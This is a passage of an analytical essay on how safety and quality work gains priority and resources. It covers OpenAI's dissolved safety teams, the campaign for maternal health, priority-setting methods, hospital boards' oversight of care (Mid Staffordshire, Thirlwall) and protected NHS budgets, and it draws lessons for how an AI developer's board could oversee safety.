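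A developer facing terms this strict would probably promise less than 20%, or nothing. A smaller promise might still serve researchers better. In the example, a guaranteed 5% of current capacity comes to 200 units over the four years, ten times what researchers would get under the literal reading of the 20% promise.

### Where the staff and their work went

OpenAI reassigned the remaining Superalignment staff, about 25 people, within the company. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved them into its broader research arm, much as Microsoft and Meta had dispersed their responsible-AI staff.

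In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April 2024, said that some former members were doing similar projects on other teams. But he also estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term safety of very powerful AI remained by August. This is one critic's estimate, and he could not speak for everyone's reasons for leaving. Still, OpenAI lost several experienced researchers that year, including co-founder John Schulman.

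In October 2024 OpenAI closed a second team, AGI Readiness, which had advised it on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at a wide range of tasks. The team's head, Miles Brundage, left at the same time. According to NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*, he thought his research would have more impact outside OpenAI, wanted to be less biased, and felt he had done what he came to do. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready. A shortage of resources was not among the main reasons he gave, so this closure is weaker evidence that safety work gets crowded out than the end of Superalignment is. The team's economic researchers moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Quartz reported, and the others joined various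 teams. *OpenAI Exodus Continues* reports that some projects went to a group called Mission Alignment.

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, created in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, also did not last long. By February 2026 OpenAI had closed the team and transferred its seven employees, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". OpenAI described the team as "a support function" that helped staff and the public understand the mission and the effects of AI, and attributed the change to routine reorganisation, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. A spokesperson said the members were doing similar work in other roles but did not say which roles.

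Despite its name, Mission Alignment was not mainly a technical research team, so its closure is weak evidence about compute for safety. OpenAI closed it and the other two teams when their leaders left or changed jobs, which suggests that the teams depended heavily on particular people. A company that treats a safety function as permanent looks for a new head when the old one leaves. OpenAI did not say where the Mission Alignment staff went, so outsiders can't check whether they were still doing the same work a year later.

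OpenAI and the press disagree about what counts as closing a team. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, which assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied it. A spokesperson told TNW that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks. Achiam, the chief futurist, has since left the company.

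## Maternal health and the contest for political priority

Campaigners for maternal health have had to persuade presidents, finance ministers and the heads of United Nations agencies, whereas OpenAI's safety researchers had to persuade a few executives to give them chips. Researchers have studied the campaigners' attempts in detail. In 1987 the World Bank, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN Population Fund launched the Safe Motherhood Initiative at a conference in Nairobi. About half a million women were dying each year from complications of pregnancy and childbirth, nearly all of them in developing countries, and good care during labour could have saved many of them. The initiative aimed to halve maternal deaths by 2000, but there were still an estimated 529,000 that year.

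Shiffman and Smith (2007), in *Generation of political priority for global health initiatives*, tried to explain why leaders had done so little about maternal health. They interviewed 23 people at the centre of the initiative, including most of its founders, and read more than 70 documents. They counted an issue as a political priority if leaders showed sustained concern about it, their organisations adopted policies on it, and resources matched its severity. By this standard, nearly all the interviewees were disappointed. The resulting framework has 11 factors in four groups.

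| Group | What helps an issue gain priority |
|---|---|
| Actors | Advocates who agree, a respected leader, a strong guiding institution, grassroots pressure |
| Ideas | A shared view of the problem among advocates, and a public case that moves the people who control resources |
| Political context | Moments when leaders are open to the issue, and international rules and bodies that support joint action |
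| The issue itself | Credible measures, a large burden of harm, and cheap, simple, proven remedies |

### Why leaders neglected half a million deaths a year

The advocates disagreed about the remedy. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmes screened pregnant women for risk and trained traditional birth attendants. An influential 1985 article in the *Lancet* argued that these measures could not prevent most maternal deaths, and that women needed access to emergency treatment when a birth went wrong. Other advocates thought this claim was exaggerated and wanted more prevention in the community, or a health worker with midwifery skills at every birth. The dispute became personal, and one interviewee called the initiative's history "one of competing camps". Another described taking her ideas to a donor who then heard different ones from a rival and could not tell who was right.

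Nobody had the standing to settle this. The initiative's coordinating group deliberately stayed small, partly because abortion was easier to discuss among few people. Its members were technical officials rather than heads of agencies. UNICEF led on child survival and the Population Fund on family planning, but no UN agency took charge of maternal deaths. In Ocasio's theory of attention, the issue had no channel of its own. "Safe motherhood doesn't have a Jim Grant", one interviewee said, referring to the UNICEF director who had championed child survival. The women most at risk were poor, had little schooling and had almost no political voice.

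World Bank officials named the initiative "safe motherhood" because they wanted a "politically unassailable" concept and knew that the US administration of the time was unwilling to support family planning abroad. *Four Challenges That Global Health Networks Face* (Shiffman, 2017) reports that many women's rights advocates objected to the term because it reduced women to their reproductive role. The officials therefore lost a natural ally. Later appeals to human rights, household income and the welfare of children didn't convince many leaders either.

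The political context improved in 2000, when UN member states agreed on the Millennium Development Goals, a set of targets for reducing poverty by 2015. One goal was to cut the maternal mortality ratio (maternal deaths per 100,000 live births) by three-quarters from its 1990 level. British aid for maternal and newborn health then rose from £0.9 million in 2001–02 to £16.2 million in 2005–06. Other donors also gave more, but one study estimated that worldwide funding was $1 billion short in 2006.

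The issue itself was also hard to promote. AIDS killed 2.9 million people a year and tuberculosis 1.6 million, so maternal deaths looked few by comparison. Vaccines can prevent some childhood diseases cheaply, but most specialists thought saving mothers required working health systems. Maternal deaths are also hard to count. A district with 5,000 births a year and 400 maternal deaths per 100,000 births should expect 20 deaths a year, but by chance alone the number will vary between about 12 and 29 in most years. A programme that prevented a quarter of the deaths would lower the expected number to 15, and nobody could tell from one year's count whether it had worked.

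Advocates discussed these uncertainties in public. One told Shiffman and Smith that this was honest but would "not convince the Minister of Finance". Still, an imprecise number was much better than none. WHO's first global estimate, published in the mid-1980s, of half a million deaths first drew the attention of agency heads.

### What changed

In the mid-2000s, prominent advocates finally agreed on a package of emergency treatment, skilled attendance at birth and reproductive health care, including family planning. They also began to present maternal deaths as a matter of women's rights and fairness. This helped them recruit heads of state and UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, who launched a Global Strategy for Women's and Children's Health in 2010. Slow progress towards the 2015 goal now worked in their favour, because governments had publicly agreed to the goal and were visibly failing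 to meet it.

Smith and Shiffman (2016), in *Setting the global health agenda*, report that the strategy had attracted $60 billion in financial commitments by August 2015, $22 billion of it new money. Aid for maternal and newborn health in 75 priority countries rose from $1.4 billion in 2003 to $4.4 billion in 2012. According to *Discourse, ideas and power in global health policy networks*, maternal mortality fell by about half between 1990 and 2015. This was a large improvement but well short of three-quarters, and political attention may account for only part of it.

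### Does the framework explain too much?

Shiffman and Smith acknowledged their framework's main weakness. No factor in it is necessary or sufficient, and they could not say how much each one matters. AIDS attracted great support even though its advocates quarrelled, and work on polio kept its funding even though the disease harmed relatively few people. With 11 unweighted factors, a researcher who already knows the outcome can nearly always find some factors that fit it.

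The maternal case shows how easily this happens. In the 2007 study, the relatively low number of deaths helped to explain why leaders neglected mothers. In 2016 Smith and Shiffman explained why mothers had received more attention than newborns, although 2.7 million newborns died each year compared with 303,000 women. The 2007 study also treats the absence of the women's movement as something that held the initiative back, while the 2016 study credits women's rights activists with giving the issue its early advantage. Both accounts can be true, since activists had raised maternal health at UN conferences before 1987 and many then kept away from the initiative, but the framework could have accommodated either one.

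Comparing several issues is a better test. A research project led by Shiffman examined three pairs of health problems: tuberculosis and pneumonia, maternal and newborn deaths, and tobacco and alcohol. In each pair, the first had received more attention despite a similar or smaller burden. Shiffman later added surgery and early childhood development, and judged how well the network of people and organisations behind each issue was working.

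| Issue | Agreement on the problem | Coalition | Governance | Global priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | Relatively cohesive | Broad | Largely cohesive | Strong |
| Tobacco | Cohesive | Relatively broad | Largely cohesive | Strong |
| Maternal deaths | Cohesive | Broad | Cohesive | Strong |
| Newborn deaths | Cohesive | Narrow but broadening | Cohesive | Moderate, growing |
| Early childhood development | Contested | Broad but unstable | Fragmented | Moderate |
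| Pneumonia | Contested | Narrow and unstable | Fragmented | Moderate |
| Surgery | Contested, improving | Narrow | Fragmented, improving | Weak, growing |
| Alcohol | Contested | Narrow | Fragmented | Weak |

All three issues with strong priority had networks that did well on every count. The link between networks and priority was weaker among the other issues. Pneumonia and alcohol, for example, had equally troubled networks but different levels of priority. Newborn survival had a cohesive network with little internal conflict, but for years nearly all its members were health professionals making technical arguments, and political leaders gave the issue only moderate attention. This suggests that specialists need allies outside their field even when they agree with each other. In American University's *Saving Millions?* (2016), Shiffman named two factors as consistently influential: presenting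 the issue in a way that concerns political elites, and engaging in its politics rather than only in technical matters.

Eight cases can't establish this firmly, especially as researchers already knew how much priority each issue had received when they judged the networks. Influence can also run the other way, because money attracts members and can force them to cooperate. Between 2002 and 2005, donors were unwilling to fund separate efforts and pushed the maternal, newborn and child health groups into one partnership. *State Support*, a published comment on Shiffman's article, argues that he underplays the role of governments. Shiffman himself said that a network's strength can't predict what happens to its issue.

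Later studies have mostly applied the framework to past cases. Walt and Gilson (2014), in *Can frameworks inform knowledge about health policy processes?*, tested it on other researchers' existing papers, and *Crises are a perpetual restart* (2025) applied it to data from earlier studies of four fragile settings. A more demanding test would be to score a group of issues now, publish the scores, and check in five years which issues had gained money. Until someone does this, the framework is most useful as a checklist, and its best-supported advice is to find allies outside one's own field.

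### Two ways to rank needs

Once several needs are on the agenda, someone has to decide between them. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin thought that people would agree on a fair procedure more easily than on the principles behind a decision. They called their procedure accountability for reasonableness. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, sets out its four conditions:

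- Relevance: decision-makers rely on reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to the choice.
- Publicity: anyone can see the decisions and the reasons for them.
- Appeals: people can challenge a decision, and decision-makers can revise it when new evidence or arguments appear.
- Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

If a hospital refuses to buy an expensive device, for example, it has to publish its reasons and let the surgeons who wanted the device contest them. The procedure doesn't determine whether the hospital should buy the device. Daniels and Sabin expected that publishing the reasons would make people more willing to accept decisions that went against them. This is partly a factual claim, and *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* (2015) set out a plan to examine it in the English bodies that bought local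 health services.

Programme budgeting and marginal analysis produces a ranking. A panel lists what each service costs and does, agrees on criteria such as health gained or fair access, and identifies services that could grow and others that could shrink. It then compares the gain from spending a little more on one service with the loss from spending a little less on another. In the version that *Rationing in an era of multiple tight constraints* describes, the panel funds an expansion only if it can find a cut that frees enough money and loses less health than the expansion gains.

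In an invented example of the method, a health authority spends £5 million on hip replacements, which produce 300 years of healthy life, and £5 million on planned heart operations, which produce 500. Surgeons first treat the patients who will benefit most, so each extra million spent on either service does less good than the one before. The table shows the years of healthy life produced as the authority moves money from hip replacements to heart operations.

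| Total moved | Lost from hips by the latest £1m | Gained in hearts by the latest £1m | Overall change so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1m | 20 | 45 | +25 |
| £2m | 40 | 35 | +20 |
| £3m | 60 | 25 | −15 |
| £4m | 80 | 15 | −80 |
| £5m | 100 | 5 | −175 |

The authority should move only £1 million. A manager who looked only at the averages, 100 years of healthy life per £1 million for hearts and 60 for hips, might close the hip service, which would lose 175 years of healthy life.

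Real panels rarely have data this good. In *Use of programme budgeting and marginal analysis as a framework*, Charles, Brown and colleagues (2016) ran the procedure for respiratory care in North Wales. Directors responsible for areas such as medicines, planning and public health sat with health professionals, and together they chose the criteria by electronic vote. This makes the people who must carry out a change more likely to support it, but also makes the result subjective. *A population-based model for priority setting across the care continuum* cites work by Peacock and colleagues in which panels' rankings matched estimates of cost-effectiveness only weakly, even when the researchers measured effectiveness by the panels' own objectives.

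### What a firm can borrow

Much of the checklist applies inside an AI developer. Safety researchers who disagree in front of executives about what they need give the executives a reason to wait. A finance chief and a head of engineering will probably respond to different arguments, as finance and health ministers do. An accident at the company or a rival may briefly make leaders willing to listen, and a safety team can use that moment if it has a costed proposal ready. WHO's estimate suggests that a rough count of serious problems found before each release would help a team more than waiting for a perfect measure.

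Marginal analysis suits compute well, and a panel using it could have caught the misallocation in the earlier example with 1,000 chips. But the panel would have to estimate the benefit of safety work, and product managers would gain from a low estimate. Safety staff would need votes on the panel, and someone senior to both groups would have to be willing to move the chips.

Accountability for reasonableness doesn't need an electorate. Daniels and Sabin first proposed it in a 1997 article about health insurers, according to *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework*. At OpenAI, it would have required executives to give reasons for refusing the Superalignment team's requests for chips and to allow an appeal. Making the reasons fully public is harder because a developer has commercial secrets and sometimes security concerns, but it could still share the reasons with its staff and board.

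Outside allies are the hardest part of the maternal health campaign for an AI safety team to reproduce. Advocates who failed with one minister could go to a donor, a women's organisation or another head of state, and the minister could not fire them. A firm has no donors or voters, and its safety staff work for the people they are trying to persuade, often under confidentiality agreements. Customers and investors have some influence, but many of them want the product sooner. A chief executive can give a safety team more chips within a week, rather than after twenty years of conferences, and can take them back just as quickly. The board is the main body inside the firm that can overrule the chief executive, so a safety team has good reason to want its figures to reach the directors. The most detailed research on how directors use such figures comes from hospitals.

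## Hospital boards and the quality of care

Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust ran Stafford Hospital, in the English Midlands, where many patients received appalling care between 2005 and 2009. Staff left some patients without food or drink, or in soiled sheets, and receptionists with no clinical training decided which emergency patients looked urgent. An NHS trust is a public body whose board includes both the executives who run the hospital and part-time non-executive directors whose job is to challenge them. The barrister Robert Francis led two inquiries into the trust. For the second, he considered evidence from more than 250 witnesses and over a million pages of documents, according to *Robert Francis QC's statement on publication of the Public Inquiry Report* (2013).

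### What the board at Mid Staffordshire was watching

The trust was short of money. In 2006–07 it set out to save £10 million, about 8% of its turnover, and cut around 150 posts. It also wanted to become a foundation trust, which would give it more control over its finances and more independence from the government. Applicants had to show that their finances were sound and that they met national targets, such as treating or admitting emergency patients within four hours. The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013) concluded that the board had sacrificed acceptable care to pursue these targets, a balanced budget and foundation status.

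Each of these goals was reasonable, since a hospital that runs out of money can't treat anyone. But each also came with a number, a deadline and an outside body that would punish failure, while poor care on the wards had none of these. When the trust applied for foundation status, one outside body assessed its finances and another its clinical standards, according to Full Fact's *First, do no harm* (2013). The trust won foundation status in February 2008, and the regulator responsible for quality opened an investigation into its death rate the following month.

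The board had plenty of warnings before then:

- In 2004 the trust's official rating fell from three stars to none.
- In January 2007 the Royal College of Surgeons described its surgical department as dysfunctional.
- In April 2007 published statistics put its deaths 27% above the number expected for its mix of patients.
- In October 2007 a nurse reported that emergency staff were falsifying waiting times to meet the four-hour target.

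These warnings came from different people over several years, and the trust had an answer to most of them. It blamed the high death rate mainly on the way staff recorded patients' illnesses. This explanation had some basis, because the expected number of deaths depends on those records. The widely repeated figure of up to 1,200 deaths has a similar weakness, since it is an estimate of excess deaths, not a count of patients killed by poor care. But the directors could have had someone check the records and also examine the care of a sample of patients who had died, because checking the records alone could only show that the hospital was better than it looked.

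Francis described a culture that gave more weight to good news than to signs of trouble. Directors also tended to regard conditions on the wards as a matter for managers. That division of labour is sensible when managers report problems honestly, but here it left the non-executives dependent on the managers whose work they were supposed to check.

### Surveys of hospital chairs

Jha and Epstein (2010), in *Hospital governance and the quality of care*, tested whether boards elsewhere had similar priorities. They sent a survey to the chairs of 1,000 non-profit acute-care hospitals in the United States (AHCJ, *When quality matters to boards hospitals do better*, 2009), and 722 replied. O'Reilly (2009) reported that only 44% put quality among the top two criteria for judging their chief executive.

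The chairs picked two priorities from six issues, which HealthLeaders listed as quality, financial performance, operations, business strategy, patient satisfaction and community benefit. Random picks would include quality a third of the time, so the 44% of chairs who chose it is a modest share, given that quality is the main purpose of a hospital. American hospital directors had long been told "no margin, no mission", and Trustee's *Governing for Quality in a ‘No-Outcome, No-Income’ World* (2010) reports that most came to see financial survival as their main duty. In Jha and Epstein's survey, 93% of boards had finance on the agenda at every meeting, compared with 63% for quality.

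Hospitals whose board chairs gave quality a high priority scored higher on a national set of quality measures, and the boards of high-performing and low-performing hospitals differed greatly in what they did. The measures mostly tracked how often a hospital gave recommended treatments, such as aspirin after a heart attack. They are a reasonable test of whether a hospital does routine things reliably, but a hospital could score well and still treat patients badly in other ways.

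No board chair at a low-scoring hospital thought it performed worse than a typical American hospital, and 58% thought it performed better. Few chairs reported any formal training in quality. A director who sees only their own hospital's figures can easily mistake a poor result for a normal one, so regular data are much more useful when they include a comparison with other hospitals.

Jha and Epstein later repeated the survey in England, where 132 of 171 chairs replied. English chairs had more expertise in quality than American ones, and their boards spent a greater share of their time on it. Yet the link between the boards' attention to quality and the hospitals' performance was generally weaker, and the English chairs also greatly overrated their hospitals. One explanation is that English boards had become too similar in their attention to quality for it to distinguish good hospitals from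 bad ones. Another possibility is that many boards spent the time without learning much from it.

### What attentive boards did

The surveys that cover specific practices are more useful. In *Engagement of Leadership in Quality Improvement Initiatives* (2006), Vaughn and colleagues found better quality scores at American hospitals where the board spent more than a quarter of its time on quality, received a formal report on it and worked closely with the doctors. Scores were also better where executives' pay depended partly on quality.

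Boards can also delegate the detail to a committee. ECRI's *Study Examines Hospital Governing Board Practices That Improve Quality of Care* (2012) summarises a study of 445 public and non-profit hospitals. The study recommended that boards consider a quality committee. A committee gives a few directors time to learn what the figures mean, but the other directors may stop paying attention unless its chair regularly brings the hardest questions back to the full board.

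*Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance* (Tsai, Jha and colleagues, 2015) combined surveys of American and English hospital boards with interviews in which researchers scored how well managers set targets, monitored results and ran daily operations. Hospitals with better management gave better care. Where boards paid more attention to quality, managers monitored it more closely, and where boards used quality measures well, managers scored higher on setting targets and running operations. This suggests that boards might affect care through managers, who track what they expect directors to ask about. Interviewing managers is also an improvement on only asking board chairs to describe themselves, though good managers could equally be the reason a board receives good data.

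For *How do hospital boards govern for quality improvement?* (2017), Jones and colleagues studied 15 English healthcare organisations over 30 months. They interviewed 65 board members, observed 24 board meetings and read the papers and minutes, then rated how well developed each board's oversight of quality improvement was. The highest-rated boards set aside time and money for long-term improvement while dealing with the government's immediate demands. They involved staff and patients, and they used data to improve care as well as to reassure themselves that it met the standard. Doctors and nurses on the board seemed especially important in bringing this about.

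The difference in how boards used data is perhaps the most practical finding. Two boards can receive the same infection chart showing every ward within its limit, and one notes that the hospital has met the standard and moves on, while the other asks why one ward has half as many infections as the rest and whether the other wards could copy it. Both boards would score the same on a survey question about agenda time. But Jones and colleagues rated boards on how they governed, so their study can't establish that patients of the highest-rated boards were any safer.

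### Do attentive boards cause better care?

Nearly all this evidence is correlational, which could be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 well-run hospitals all score 90 for quality, 100 struggling ones all score 80, and boards make no difference to the scores. Well-run hospitals attract careful directors, however, so 80 of them have attentive boards, compared with 30 of the struggling ones. Hospitals with attentive boards will then average about 87, and those with inattentive boards about 82. A researcher who didn't know which hospitals were well run could wrongly credit the boards with the five-point difference.

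*Governance Around Quality of Care at Hospitals* (Jha and Epstein, 2011) found that board chairs at American hospitals that treat a disproportionate number of black patients were less likely than chairs at other hospitals to report expertise in quality. Many of these hospitals have less money, which could affect both the training of their directors and the care of their patients. Better care may also lead boards to discuss quality more, since directors may enjoy the subject more when the news is good.

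A stronger study would randomly choose half of a large group of hospitals, give their boards training and a standard quality report, and compare changes in patient care between the two halves over several years. None of the studies above did this. Jones and colleagues came nearest, because their fieldwork was part of an evaluation of a board training programme, but their main results compare hospitals with each other.

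Even so, the evidence is good enough to justify steps that take little effort, such as giving quality an hour on the board's agenda and sending directors a regular report. Directors can hardly correct a problem they never hear about. The case for tying executives' pay to quality is weaker, because such incentives can do harm if they reward the wrong measure.

### What the Countess of Chester's board was not told

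The Thirlwall Inquiry, which reported on 15 September 2026, examined a board that lacked even basic information, at the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England. Deaths on the hospital's unit for newborn babies rose sharply in 2015 and 2016. Juries later convicted Lucy Letby, a nurse on the unit, of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder others. The commission that investigates possible miscarriages of justice is considering whether she should be able to appeal. A board needs to know about an unusual rise in deaths, whatever the cause.

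According to Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report*, the inquiry found that the board did not routinely receive information about these deaths. The hospital did not enter them in its risk register (the list of dangers that managers report upwards) until July 2016, about a year after the problem became apparent. Even then, it scored the risk to its reputation above the risk to patients. Mondaq's *Thirlwall Inquiry Report* notes that staff had also failed to record sudden deteriorations and had graded deaths as less serious than they were. The figures would therefore have been unreliable even if the board had asked for them.

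The directors eventually heard about the doctors' suspicions. Two paediatricians attended an extraordinary board meeting on 14 July 2016, and the trust's chairman later recalled one of them calling the suspicions about Letby the "elephant in the room", the BBC (2024) reported. The board accepted the executives' proposals, which did not include calling the police, and the hospital did not contact them until May 2017. One non-executive took his concerns to the director of nursing but did not persuade the others.

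In *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report*, Ham (2026) argues that the inquiry was too lenient with the directors. Under the code of governance for NHS trusts, the board is ultimately responsible for failures of care and should give quality as much attention as finance. Ham, who has served on several NHS boards, explains that this is difficult because non-executives typically work three or four days a month, most have no clinical training, and they rely on the executives for information and advice. His remedies include directors with clinical expertise, training in how to read clinical data, and regular visits to the wards. The chairman in this case was an experienced NHS leader, so experience alone was evidently not enough.

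The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45* recommends that by 31 March 2027 all hospital trusts set up board-level monitoring of every death of a baby or child, and a route decided in advance for taking worrying patterns to senior management. Each hospital with a newborn unit should also name someone to enter and review its data at least weekly and report to the board at least every six months. If the data require immediate action, that person should tell the medical director and the board at once. The Countess of Chester Hospital has told the inquiry that its board now receives a formal report of every newborn death.

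Two other 2026 reviews of English maternity care found similar weaknesses. Baroness Amos, who led a national investigation, judged from trusts' documents that boards were not "sufficiently curious", according to Mondaq's *Amos Report*. The Chartered Governance Institute's *Ockenden review holds governance lessons for boards across the NHS* criticises boards for accepting untested assurances. Thirteen years after the second Francis report, English hospitals have plenty of advice on this subject. A national register already holds more than 700 recommendations on maternity and newborn care, and the government has promised a single tracker to monitor whether hospitals carry them out, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government to act on Thirlwall patient safety recommendations* (2026).

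### Figures for an AI developer's board

The directors of an AI developer may also have a legal duty to oversee serious risks, and they depend on executives for information much as hospital directors do. Few of them could judge an evaluation of a new model unaided, and they see the company for a few days a month at most. The table lists some measures they could receive regularly. Each could mislead them if managers were under pressure to make it look good.

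| Measure | What directors could learn from it | How it could improve while safety did not |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planned tests that evaluators finished on the final model | Whether a launch date cut testing short | Managers plan fewer or easier tests |
| Serious findings still open at release, and who accepted each risk | Which dangers the company knowingly took on | Staff grade the findings as less serious |
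| Compute that safety teams requested, received and used | Whether approved chips arrived | Managers relabel product work as safety |
| Security incidents, and the time taken to detect them | How well the company controls access to its models | Staff look less hard or record less |
| Departures and vacancies in safety teams | Whether the teams can do their work | Managers fill senior posts with beginners |
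| Concerns that staff raised, and the time taken to answer | Whether bad news reaches senior people | Staff learn to keep quiet |

Hospitals offer some guidance on presenting these figures. The board should see each one beside the result for the previous release and, where available, other companies' results, because hospital chairs judged their own performance poorly without comparisons. A named person outside the product teams should prepare the report. An AI developer may release several models in six months, so that is probably too long between reports. An agreed route for urgent findings would suit an AI developer as well as a hospital.

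The last column of the table describes Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people have a reason to influence it. The nurse's complaint at Mid Staffordshire describes a clear example. The four-hour target existed because long waits harm patients, but staff improved the figures by falsifying the times while patients waited just as long.

Counts of reported problems are especially risky as targets. Suppose one developer has 50 serious flaws in its models and finds and reports 40 of them, while another has 100 and reports only 10. A board that rewarded low counts would reward the second developer, even though it has twice as many flaws and missed 90 of them.

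A board could protect the measure by having an outside team test the evaluators. The team would secretly plant 20 known flaws in a trial version of a model and count how many the evaluators found. If they found 16, the detection rate would be roughly 80%, and the board could take that into account when reading the other figures, although planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Directors could also choose one evaluation at random each quarter, read it in full, and question the people who did it, with their managers out of the room.

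Executive pay needs the most care because, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus for one safety measure would draw effort away from work that the measure doesn't capture. Directors could instead judge safety each year from a wide range of evidence. Their judgement would be harder to manipulate than a formula but easier to influence with a good presentation, so they would need good independent sources of information to judge well.

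## Protected budgets in the English health service

A hospital board that learns its newborn unit is short of staff still has to find the money, and will have to defend that spending again next year. Some public budgets have rules that decide part of this in advance. In England, mental health services have a spending floor, meaning that spending on them must grow at or above a set rate. The public health grant, which pays local councils for preventive work such as stop-smoking services, is ring-fenced, so councils may spend it only on public health, but ministers decide how large it is.

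### A floor under mental health spending

The Mental Health Investment Standard began in 2016. It applies to the local National Health Service (NHS) bodies that plan care and pay hospitals and other providers. These are now called integrated care boards (ICBs), and there were 42 in March 2026.

In its audit brief, NHS England (2019), the national body that oversees the service, asked the ICBs' predecessors to state publicly whether their mental health spending had grown by a greater percentage than their overall funding. By 2023/24, mental health spending only had to grow at the same rate as funding, according to an accountant's report for NHS Somerset. For example, an ICB that spent £200 million on mental health and then received 4% more funding had to spend at least £208 million. If it spent only £205 million, NHS England would add the missing £3 million to its next target.

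Qualifying services in NHS England's *Mental Health Investment Standard (MHIS)* include talking therapies, crisis teams, psychiatric wards and children's mental health care. The standard generally excludes dementia, learning disabilities and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Spending on specialist midwives counts as maternity spending. Spending is harder to classify when a contract covers several services or a patient has several conditions. If a patient has both depression and dementia, a clinician may have to estimate how much of the cost of care relates to the depression.

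Until 2024/25, a senior official at each ICB signed a public statement of compliance, and an independent accountant checked it. NHS England's *Assurance engagement of the mental health investment standard 2024/25* told accountants to trace samples of spending back to contracts and invoices, but not to review clinical judgements. The penalties were mild. An ICB that wrongly claimed to have met the standard had to correct its statement and explain the error.

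These checks found problems. In Mid and South Essex ICS, the accountant could not tell whether many of the items sampled for 2022/23 were mental health spending, and so gave no assurance about the ICB's statement. This is evidence of poor records rather than cheating. NHS England caused some of the confusion. It acknowledged in its *Frequently asked questions for independent review of Mental Health Investment Standard (MHIS)* that some ICBs could have read its guidance as telling them to count all stimulant drugs, including those prescribed for other conditions. North East and North Cumbria ICB's *Mental health investment standard* reports that the accountants accepted its 2021/22 statements except on a few technical points.

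From 2025/26 an ICB only has to confirm its compliance in its annual report and accounts. Baroness Merron, a health minister, told a parliamentary committee that reporting was well established and no longer justified the cost of a separate review, according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Baroness Merron* (2026).

### Full compliance and a falling share

Merron expected that all ICBs had met the standard in 2024/25, although accountants had not finished their reviews. Ministers forecast in the government's annual statement, UK Parliament's *Health Investment* (2026), that all of them would also meet it in 2025/26.

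Yet mental health's share of NHS spending has fallen every year since 2023/24, when it was 9.0%, according to Centre for Mental Health's *Mental health at risk of missing out on funding after government changes*. The table combines the government's latest figures with those for 2024/25 in Healthcare Management's *Government confirms drop in share of mental health spend*.

| | Mental health spending | NHS baseline | Share |
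|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | £14.9bn | £170.2bn | 8.78% |
| 2025/26 | £15.7bn | £180.8bn | 8.68% |
| 2026/27 (forecast) | £16.1bn | £191.6bn | 8.40% |

Both records can be true because the standard and the share are based on different totals. An ICB's target depended on growth in its main allocation, while the share is a percentage of nearly all regular NHS spending. For example, NHS England funds general practice through a separate allocation, so extra money for general practice lowers mental health's share without raising any ICB's target. Ministers attributed the falling share to investment in general practice and, for 2026/27, in technology and community services.

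Mental health spending rose by £0.9 billion after inflation between 2023/24 and 2026/27, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Services* (2026). The government had no estimate of what spending would have been if its share had stayed constant. Roughly calculated, a 9.0% share of the 2026/27 baseline would be about £17.2 billion, or £1.1 billion more than forecast spending. This overstates the loss, because the baseline now includes some items that the government did not count before.

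The floor itself is now lower. HSJ's *Wes Streeting pledges to support mental health investment standard* reported that officials considered dropping the standard in late 2024 to free up money for other priorities and local deficits. Streeting, then the health secretary, kept it for 2025/26. For the next three years, however, NHS England requires only "flat real funding growth", so mental health spending has to keep up with inflation but not with the ICB's funding.

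Over those three years, the basic growth in ICBs' main allocations is 2.7%, 2.9% and 3.2%. Under the old rule, an ICB that spent £200 million on mental health in 2025/26 would have had to spend about £218 million in 2028/29. If inflation is 2% a year, the new rule requires about £212 million. The House of Commons Health and Social Care Committee's *Mental Health Expenditure* (2026) asked the government why it was holding mental health to real-terms growth. Merron replied that the standard was a minimum rather than a cap. That is correct, but an ICB with a deficit has little reason to exceed it.

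### A ring fence around the public health grant

The public health grant is ring-fenced, so councils can't spend it on roads or libraries, but ministers can still cut it. The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) paid councils about £3.9 billion in 2025/26. According to the Health Foundation's *Investing in the public health grant* (2025), the largest planned uses were services for children under six, mostly health visitors (£0.9 billion); drug and alcohol services for adults (£0.8 billion); and sexual health (£0.6 billion).

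Councils can spend the grant on any of their public health functions, although £152.8 million of the 2026/27 grant is ring-fenced for smoking and £1.1 billion for drugs and alcohol. According to the Local Government Association, the chief executive or finance director must confirm jointly with the director of public health that the council has kept to the grant's conditions, and DHSC carries out its own checks. Councils can carry unspent money into the following year, so they have no reason to spend it wastefully in March.

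These protections did not prevent a large cut. The Health Foundation calculated that the grant fell by 26% per person after inflation between 2015/16 and 2025/26, while government spending on the NHS rose. It expected spending on sexual health services to fall by 32% over the same period, and on adult drug and alcohol services by 25%. Cuts tended to be larger in poorer areas. Blackpool, the most deprived area, lost £43 per person.

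The cut also looks like poor value. The Health Foundation cites research that an extra year of healthy life costs about £3,800 through councils' public health work and £13,500 through the NHS. These are averages, and programmes vary a good deal. But if the figures are roughly right for the last pound spent on each, marginal analysis would have supported moving money towards the grant.

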